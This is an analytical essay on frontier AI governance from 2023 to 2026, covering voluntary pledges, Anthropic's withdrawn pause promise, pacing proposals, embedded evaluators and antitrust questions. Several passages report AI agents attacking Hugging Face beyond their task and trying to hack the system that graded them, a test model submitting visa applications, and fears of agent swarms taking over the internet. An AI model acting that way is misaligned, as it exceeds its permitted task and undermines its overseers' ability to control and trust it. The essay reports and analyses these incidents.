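The watermarking promise shows more clearly how commercial cost shaped the pledge. The companies promised to label AI-generated sound and images but not text, which was the main product of several of them. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had built a highly accurate tool for marking text written by ChatGPT and had withheld it for about a year. In a survey by the company, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it marked their text and a rival did not. OpenAI had other reasons for withholding the tool, including a worry that it would stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language.

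OpenAI broke no promise here. But the survey describes a small prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that marked its text would have lost customers only if it acted alone. Joint pledges are supposed to solve such problems, and this pledge did not address this one. Kak's prediction therefore fits the contents of the pledge better than the companies' record of keeping it, because the evidence on that record depends too much on disclosure to settle the question.

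The 2026 accord may require even less change from the companies than the 2023 pledges did. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had previously committed to them.

### Khan's comparison with social media

On 4 October 2026 Khan, a leading figure of the antimonopoly left, gave the fullest version of the objection to the accord. She said that about a decade ago social media companies also suggested that existing laws did not fit their new technology and offered to police themselves. She blamed innumerable harms on the unchecked dominance of those companies and said it would be "an enormous mistake to repeat that playbook", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).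 She wanted Congress to legislate, as it had for railways, medicines and nuclear power, and has also argued for using existing laws.

The comparison is apt in at least one way, since the man who drafted the accord runs the company that paid the $5 billion. It also points to a common cause. Social media companies earned money from their users' attention while others bore much of the harm, and the victims of the hacking incidents were similarly outside organisations, such as Hugging Face and an Australian health agency. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, made this point to the Associated Press, saying that the American people bear the consequences of the labs' unsafe decisions and that reducing the harm would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" behind those decisions. The accord does not address this milder form of the profit-motive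 objection, because a lab that neglects safety still keeps whatever it gains.

The analogy is weaker as a prediction. Social media companies spent years disputing that their products did much harm, but some AI executives say openly that theirs could be catastrophic. According to Basu, Anthropic warned prospective investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked share prospectus. An executive who believes that has a personal reason to want the controls to work that the head of a photo-sharing app lacked. Khan is unimpressed by such candour. She pointed to reports that companies were "very much on notice" that their systems could behave as they did, and asked why they kept building them the same way.

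Other progressives were blunter. Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), published within hours of the signing, put the criticism of "self-policing" in its headline and reported continuing calls for stronger action than a nonbinding pledge.

Emily Bender had said much the same of the earlier pledge. She told Tech Brew that it had "no teeth" and that governments should regulate in the public interest instead of compromising with companies. She also objected to a passage on studying how models use tools and whether they can copy themselves, which she thought reflected hype rather than "grounded thinking about actual risks". That criticism has held up less well. By 2026, AI agents with access to tools had broken into real organisations. The passage was among the more far-sighted parts of the document, although including it did not prevent the break-ins.

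### The case for pledges as a first draft of law

Defenders of the two pledges do not usually claim that promises are enough. Zuckerberg and Amodei both told reporters that the accord was "a start". Amodei, who wants frontier development to slow down, also said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, defended the accord as a balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, including on safety.

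The stronger argument is that a pledge can be in place within weeks and can later give lawmakers a working example to copy. Companies that have promised to do something cannot easily tell a legislature that it is impossible. Their promises also give journalists and employees a standard to hold them to. Wang and colleagues could score the companies only because the companies had made promises.

There is some evidence that voluntary pledges can become legal requirements. In October 2023, three months after the first pledge, Biden signed an executive order that made part of it mandatory by requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. California did something similar with the Seoul commitments in 2025, when it passed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

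Trump ended the federal duty when he revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The example shows that a pledge can lead to binding rules, but a president can withdraw an executive order as easily as sign one, so it takes a legislature to make those rules last.

Critics worry that a pledge will take the place of a law. A president who thinks the industry is already policing itself has less reason to sign a bill. Trump gave them grounds for this worry on the day the accord was signed, when he promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". His adviser David Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu reads as a claim that the job was done.

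It is hard to tell how much legislation the pledges have displaced. Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI safety since 2023, but it might not have passed one without the pledges either. Bender herself suggested at the time that the Biden White House had turned to the companies because a divided Congress left it few other options. If she was right, the alternative to the 2023 pledge was inaction. The accord is more open to the charge of displacing regulation, since the White House was discussing a proposal for a regulator when Zuckerberg produced his draft.

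### What has happened under the accord

The accord began without a timetable or anyone to supervise it. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump said its remit includes making sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", so the same officials are supposed to supervise the labs and help them win the race.

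An incident at Anthropic prompted the force's first action. A model the company was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The force then adopted a charter. It told the labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). This is sterner than anything in the accord, though it carried no stated penalty.

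On 3 December officials met the six companies and agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The wording on the boards is looser, as each company "will aim to have" its independent committee meet by the end of January to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

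The dates make the accord easier to judge than the 2023 commitments, which had none. Anyone will be able to see in January whether the six companies have each hired an auditor. But hiring one is a modest requirement, particularly for labs that already had safety teams and worked with outside evaluators. The companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, and the commitments remain voluntary.

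## Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic went well beyond the fairly modest pledges that several companies had made to the White House. It promised on its own to stop training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, calls the original policy the strongest safety commitment that any frontier lab had made. The withdrawal is therefore important evidence on whether one company can hold back in a race.

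### Thresholds, safeguards and the promise to stop

Anthropic (2023) loosely based the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on the American rules for labs that handle dangerous germs, which require stricter precautions for deadlier organisms. The policy sorted AI models into safety levels. Level 1 covered systems that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program, and Level 2 covered the chatbots of 2023. A model would reach Level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

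At each level, Anthropic had to have security against theft of a model's weights before training it, and defences against misuse before releasing it. If Anthropic became able to build a model before it could meet these requirements, it would pause.

Anthropic timed its tests to prevent a model from crossing a danger threshold unnoticed. It planned to test for dangerous abilities each time a model's effective computation, which counts better training methods as well as extra hardware, grew fourfold. It aimed for the tests to trigger a warning while the model was still at a sixth of the effective computation at which it would become dangerous. A model that narrowly missed triggering a warning would therefore be tested again after growing fourfold, before it could become dangerous.

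Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It said in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from rivals' models would not make the same risk acceptable from its own. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state on the verge of causing a global disaster. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to a British government proposal, described the policy as one the company was "unilaterally adopting" and the pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

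Anthropic soon widened the exception. A footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, trace this clause to the policy's second version, of October 2024. They conclude that the clause made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle.

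### The February 2026 revision

Anthropic met the Level 3 requirements in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) reported that doing so was feasible at reasonable cost and led it to build better classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for help with weapons. Without the policy, it would probably have done less. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* how the goal forced busy teams across the company to cooperate on a problem that many would otherwise have neglected.

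The revision kept the Level 3 safeguards but dropped the promise to pause if future safeguards were not ready. It also moved the most expensive future requirement, security good enough to stop foreign states from stealing a model, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. As Williams and Freund describe the change, Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not match them. It now starts with looser ones and tightens them if rivals tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead.

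An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes some promises to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. It also promises to delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards and its own are worse.

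In the prisoner's dilemma, this second promise is arguably better than the original. If a rival expected Anthropic to pace regardless, it would get 6 by racing and 4 by pacing. If it expected Anthropic to pace only in return, it would get 2 by racing and 4 by pacing, so it would have a reason to slow down. But the rival would have to believe a company that had just withdrawn an earlier promise. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about every competitor near the frontier, and it admitted that it would often lack the information.

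Anthropic replaced the old promise with a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of public goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover some models that only its staff use, and in them Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. An outside reviewer has to examine a report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed significant material from the public version. Anthropic's own officers and governing bodies decide whether both conditions hold.

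The company gave several reasons for the rewrite. It had hoped that a model's crossing a threshold would alarm governments and other labs into acting, but it was hard to tell when a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are released before such trials finish. The federal government had shifted its focus towards competitiveness, and no single company could provide the security that later levels seemed to require. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged the highest grade of protection for model weights "currently not possible".

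### Rivals or investors

Anthropic's central argument was that if it stopped while rivals carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

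Karnofsky goes further than his employer, which calls the situation a collective action problem. He denies that today's race fits the prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. But the dilemma predicts exactly that response. His argument is stronger if those companies would refuse even a mutual pause, because then no voluntary agreement could work and only governments could stop them.

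Socialists blame the company's profit motive. Couldry's essay in Jacobin is about AI companies in general, but it clearly applies to promises like this one. He quotes the claim by OpenAI's chief scientist that building self-improving AI "is the only way to remain at the AI frontier". This implies that a company that must stay at the frontier to satisfy its investors will not keep a promise that could make it fall behind, however carefully the promise is worded. Couldry wants societies to confront the conflict between profit and human life, which no company policy can do.

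*Is AI going to kill us all?* (Wittekindt 2026), an essay for the Revolutionary Communist International, implies that a pause would miss the point even if Anthropic kept its word. Wittekindt objects that a handful of monopolies have taken the product of humanity's collective labour without paying for it and now sell it back. A pause would leave them owning it. He also considers runaway self-improvement impossible with today's technology, so he sees little for a pause to prevent. That claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its newest model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but his complaint about ownership does not depend on it.

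Some critics who are not socialists also distrust investors. Gallagher, who writes about safety policies tracked by the watchdog group the Midas Project, recalls a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that labs would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They reasoned that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate limits on their returns, so even a company founded to make AI safe would have to behave like a profit maximiser to keep its funding.

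### What the timing suggests

The two explanations overlap, because falling behind a rival costs a company money, but they differ on when a company would weaken its promise. Pressure from rivals would lead Anthropic to weaken its policy after another lab moved ahead without safeguards, while pressure from investors would lead it to do so when the policy threatened a product or a share sale, whatever rivals were doing.

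| Date | What Anthropic loosened | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | It could lower its safeguards if a rival neared a threshold without equivalent ones | Its own models would then add little to the risk |
| March 2025 | It no longer had to define tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one | Dangerous abilities do not come grouped in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Theft by a few employees was a small part of the risk at that level |
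| February 2026 | It no longer promised to pause if future safeguards were not ready | A lone pause could leave the least careful labs setting the pace |

Anthropic cited rivals in the first and last cases, but both times it named no company that had crossed a threshold. It acted on a forecast about its rivals. The 2024 clause covered something that might happen, and in 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

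The changes in 2025 fit the other explanation better. Both came in the two months before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated the Level 3 safeguards. As the launch approached, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. But no one has shown that either change spared Anthropic a pause, and its reason for excluding insiders is plausible. The main danger at Level 3 was that large numbers of users would find a way around the safeguards, a danger that an employee with a stolen copy would hardly affect.

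The most telling evidence about 2026 comes from Karnofsky, an insider who rejects the socialists' conclusion. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to have the required security ready by then without something like a pause, perhaps for years. He wrote that declaring a model had crossed the line "could be extremely damaging to the company", and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed it. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result, but he is describing a commercial danger that bore on a safety assessment.

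So Anthropic withdrew the promise when its own progress was about to make it hard to keep. This counts against the idea that a particular rival forced the decision, though the promise would have been hard to keep largely because rivals might not pause too. The timing makes pressure from investors a likelier explanation than pressure from rivals, but doesn't rule out the latter.

OpenAI similarly revised its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent of Anthropic's policy, in April 2025 so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Gallagher reports, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. That rating appeared to require safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. Rather than cite a rival's conduct, OpenAI argued that the wording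 was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability it had no robust way of measuring. Outside analysts Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler found the wording clear.

A better test would be a case in which rivals could not gain from a lab's restraint. California's 2025 law on safety frameworks comes close because it covers all large frontier developers. Just before it took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to comply with it, leaving its detailed policy outside the law. Gallagher interprets this as Anthropic minimising its obligations. However, the law holds each lab to its own document, so a stricter one would still have bound only Anthropic.

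Anthropic still promises to delay when it is clearly ahead, and that promise would be a better test, because if the company had a highly capable model and a secure lead and still pressed on, it could not blame its competitors. Its lobbying is also informative. Williams and Freund argue that a company which believes only collective action can work should be campaigning hard for strong regulation, and that Anthropic does less than its own reasoning requires.

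The choice of remedy depends on whether the pressure to race comes only from rivals or also from investors. If rivals are the whole problem, a law imposing the old policy on every lab would solve it, and the labs could remain private companies. If investors are a separate problem, they will also pay for lobbying against such a law and for lawyers to read it narrowly, so the reward for racing has to fall too. OpenAI tried to reduce that reward by capping its investors' profits, but has since abandoned the cap. Some safety advocates doubt that changing who owns a lab would slow it down.

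### The charge of a broken promise

Many safety advocates accepted Anthropic's reasoning about rivals but were still angry. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to the mast. Another pointed to the money that Amodei and Karnofsky's family stood to make when Anthropic listed its shares. Karnofsky had already written in the original post that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but he accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it was binding. The critics have the stronger argument about 2023, when the policy's only exception for other developers' conduct was an extreme emergency.

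Williams and Freund, who also disliked the revision at first, came to think admitting the limits was better than keeping a promise Anthropic would not honour. They still worried that other labs would copy the retreat without the new reports. Mowshowitz raised the same worry in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asking why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic could not.

Some critics also proposed remedies. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion wanted Amodei to tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable, arguing that frontier labs help create the political will they say is missing. This would be a much smaller sacrifice for Anthropic than pausing on its own. Gallagher concludes that the old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic, and wants someone other than the companies to write the standards. One model is American accounting, where a nonprofit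 board writes the rules under a federal regulator. Another is a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which the government would choose the outcomes it wanted and license private bodies to work out the technical methods.

Anthropic defends carrying on in the meantime by arguing that a careful lab that drops out can no longer do safety research at the frontier. That is a coherent reason to build something one fears, but any lab could give it. In April Anthropic had also added a line to the policy confirming that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, a freedom every other lab has too.

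## The lab leaders' call to slow down together in September 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone, saying that rivals might carry on. Five months later, employees of several labs asked the US government to help with a slowdown that everyone would join. In September, Dario Amodei proposed a plan for such a slowdown, and the leaders of three rival labs endorsed it within hours.

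### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, in which AI builds better AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. The signatories feared that it could speed up progress until nobody could understand or control the resulting systems.

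The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later reached 1,386. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies. On the day Meta AI's chief scientist signed, however, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

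The signatories wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party's support, according to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the labs hoped for neutral, government-backed checks that would hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The government was already delaying models that summer, but with few rules. Export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks.

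Critics raised three objections at once. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, suspected bad faith: "It is their company. They could just stop." Others objected that the market leaders were entrenching themselves by keeping competitors from catching up.

Catalini's question is a strong objection to a slowdown by American labs alone, but the signatories wanted an international effort, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, commented that it would work only if it was international. Sinofsky was right that the executives who signed could have slowed their own companies. But as with Musk in 2023, the fact that they carried on does not prove they were insincere, because slowing down alone would set a company back so much. Sinofsky's complaint is stronger against whichever lab is ahead, since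 it can slow a little without losing its place. The letter contained no rules that could shut out a competitor, so the entrenchment objection applied better to what some signatories proposed elsewhere. The Next Web reported that Amodei had already suggested an agency that could test frontier models and halt a dangerous release, which might burden challengers more than the leading labs.

### Amodei's three steps

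On 12 September Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He was persuaded by AI's much faster progress since about the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI helping to build its successors, and by the behavior of OpenAI's agents, which had attacked Hugging Face, a target unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

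His plan has three steps:

- *Embedded evaluators.* Each lab gives a team of outside assessors ongoing, employee-like access. They check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both finished models and the training that produces them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step immediately, whatever its rivals did.
- *Coordination among democracies.* Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, and the labs later asked for an antitrust exemption.
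- *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, chiefly China's, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Agreed limits on progress would slow the labs down, which the evaluators could not do by themselves. The evaluators would let each lab see whether the others are keeping an agreement, which raises the trust that Askell and her co-authors called *p*. Amodei therefore made a firm promise only about the least demanding part of the plan, since a lab loses little ground to its rivals by letting a few outsiders in.

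He also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argued that studying current models would be worthwhile, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Labs in democracies probably could not gain that much time by themselves. As Berkowitz reported, Amodei wrote that they could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, or Chinese projects would pull ahead. If China is only months behind, an agreement among American labs can gain only months. The rest of the year or two would have to come from an agreement with China, which the labs have the least control over.

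### What the rival leaders endorsed

Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, quoted the essay an hour after it appeared and added, "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details "need working through".

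Altman accepted both the goal and the first step, while Musk and Hassabis endorsed the general direction without committing their companies to anything specific. Berkowitz pointed out that the labs still had to agree on what "slow" and the promised oversight meant. They had not settled how much to slow down, how to measure the slowdown or who could let them speed up again.

Altman did make one potentially costly decision when he said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Postponing the sale delays a source of money, but a private company can still train models as fast as before.

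David Sacks, the Trump ally who later praised the White House accord, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture". The left shared his suspicion, but wanted the government to do more.

### Karpf and the comparison with Enron's auditor

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere and agrees with him that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he objects that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, on terms that suit Anthropic and that Anthropic can revise when they constrain it. He would rather see the Federal Trade Commission hold companies liable for harm, as Lina Khan had suggested. Anthropic's retreat in February lends some support to his doubts that its proposals will last.

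Embedded evaluators are his main example. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that the supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that such monitoring does not work without the threat of heavy fines.

He then asked who would pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn similar salaries, he argued, the money will come from people deeply invested in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much for similar work at the next desk, they will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. He therefore expected that evaluation would become a revolving door into the industry, or that the evaluators would be "utterly outmatched".

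Karpf likened the result to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Enron paid Andersen, its auditor, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work, so Andersen had a lot to lose by upsetting its client.

The comparison complicates Karpf's argument, because American law already required Enron to have an outside auditor. That requirement did not make the audit independent, because Enron chose and paid the auditor. If Congress required embedded evaluators, it would still have to decide who picks them, who pays them and what happens when a lab ignores them.

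### The dispute over METR's independence

As an example of an evaluator, Amodei named METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) answered no.

METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shared a research centre with some lab staff. SE Gyges argued that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR also had only about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands, and Anthropic could end METR's access at any time.

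METR's funding is harder to judge. METR refuses cash from labs for its services but accepts free use of their models for research, which SE Gyges valued in the millions of dollars. It also received $10 million from a RAND programme funded by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, led the February rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy and is married to Anthropic's president. SE Gyges suspected a tacit understanding that the RAND money would go to METR, but admitted having no proof.

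These ties amount to a conflict of interest by the standards of financial auditing. They do not show that METR has softened a finding, and its published work suggests that it is willing to contradict Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about models automating AI research. METR then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the report.

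A second disagreement followed in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic said the speed-up plausibly did exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

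Doubling matters because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply to models that could compress two years of progress into one. An evaluator controlled by Anthropic would have had good reason not to challenge that number. Still, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, and that was the question with the most money at stake. It would be harder for METR to stay independent if it concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to keep developing, and it would have no power to stop the company.

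### What the evaluators can see and publish

The labs published their terms after Karpf and SE Gyges had written. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should have no equity in the lab they assess and no financial dependence on it. Besides METR, Anthropic was working with SecureBio and Accenture and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Those other evaluators get less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

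OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Pilots, including four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | Employee-like, for a team of six | Models, records and staff chosen to suit each assignment |
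| Publication | No company veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, and for delays |

Anthropic supplies METR's team with equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which gives the first results, says that Anthropic used its power to redact to remove most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it could not discuss.

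Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since a description of how one lab speeds up its research could help another lab to race. But readers cannot check whether every cut served that purpose. A government inspector could have read the same evidence and acted on it without publishing it. This is a practical argument for the public supervision that Karpf prefers.

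OpenAI's terms drew more criticism. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

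Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a worrying test result. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, which is harder without access to Slack. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

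Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the deal. That right gives readers some protection against a falsely reassuring report, but they still don't learn what the engineer said.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomed the voluntary pilot but concluded that it fell short of Altman's promise. He noticed that OpenAI had presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning the stronger pledge.

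The terms partly answer Karpf's question about money. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations, so it is not in Andersen's position. But so much of its income came from employees of OpenAI's main rival that even a harsh report on OpenAI could look partial.

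To limit the revolving door, OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, both standard precautions in other industries. These measures do not narrow the pay gap that Karpf expects to draw evaluators into the labs.

### Sanders's demand for a halt

Bernie Sanders did not think a slower race was enough. When Amodei's essay appeared, Sanders was already pushing for a mandatory pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first might be the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. In December, despite the leaders' offer, Sanders was still urging the Senate to impose a pause and a ban.

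In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a halt both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the world would lose AI's benefits. But he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Inspectors could, however, enforce a halt more easily than a pacing agreement. Under a ban on training above some level, any run over that level would be a violation. Under a pacing agreement, the same run might be legal, and inspectors would have to work out whether the lab was improving its models too quickly.

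### Whether any lab had slowed by December

By early December, there was no public evidence that any lab had slowed its development. The best evidence about Anthropic suggests the opposite. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff on the October assessment judged that the company was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast.

Amodei had committed Anthropic to evaluators, not to a lower speed, so the company had not broken a promise. It may have been moving more slowly than it could have. Amodei had written that progress would "still seem fast" under pacing, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a lab is holding back.

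In November, OpenAI published a record of how well its base models predict text. METR calculated from this record that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Most of the 2026 period came before Altman endorsed pacing, so the figure shows how fast OpenAI was progressing but provides little evidence about whether it slowed down afterwards.

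Release dates are a poor guide to whether labs have slowed down. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn, but a lab can keep a model from customers and still use it to build the next one. Counting chips would miss improvements in training methods. It would be better for evaluators to measure at regular intervals how fast a lab's internal models improve, and compare that with the rate before September. They could publish a figure like METR's 1.97 without revealing the methods behind it.

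METR is well placed to make that comparison because it works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. However, its first assignments at OpenAI cover the systems that monitor models and misbehaviour in one very large training run, and neither involves measuring speed. In November Amodei was still proposing speed limits, this time in a federal law.

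## The request for an antitrust exemption and the cartel lawsuit

In a September essay, Dario Amodei invited rival labs to agree on a slower pace. Such an agreement may be illegal in the United States. Amodei acknowledged this and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Six days later, four customers sued Anthropic and three of its rivals for conspiring to slow down.

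### How American law treats an agreement to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade", so a plaintiff must first show that rivals agreed to something. A lab that pauses on its own does not break Section 1, however much its customers lose. Several labs do not break it either if they slow down at the same time merely because each is watching the others. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat that kind of parallel caution as an agreement.

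If rivals did agree, the court decides how closely to examine the agreement. Some agreements are illegal *per se*, or automatically, and the defendants cannot argue that theirs did more good than harm. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, meaning what the parties develop, make or sell. Courts skip a full inquiry in these cases because such agreements so rarely benefit customers that it would usually be wasted effort. They assess most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm.

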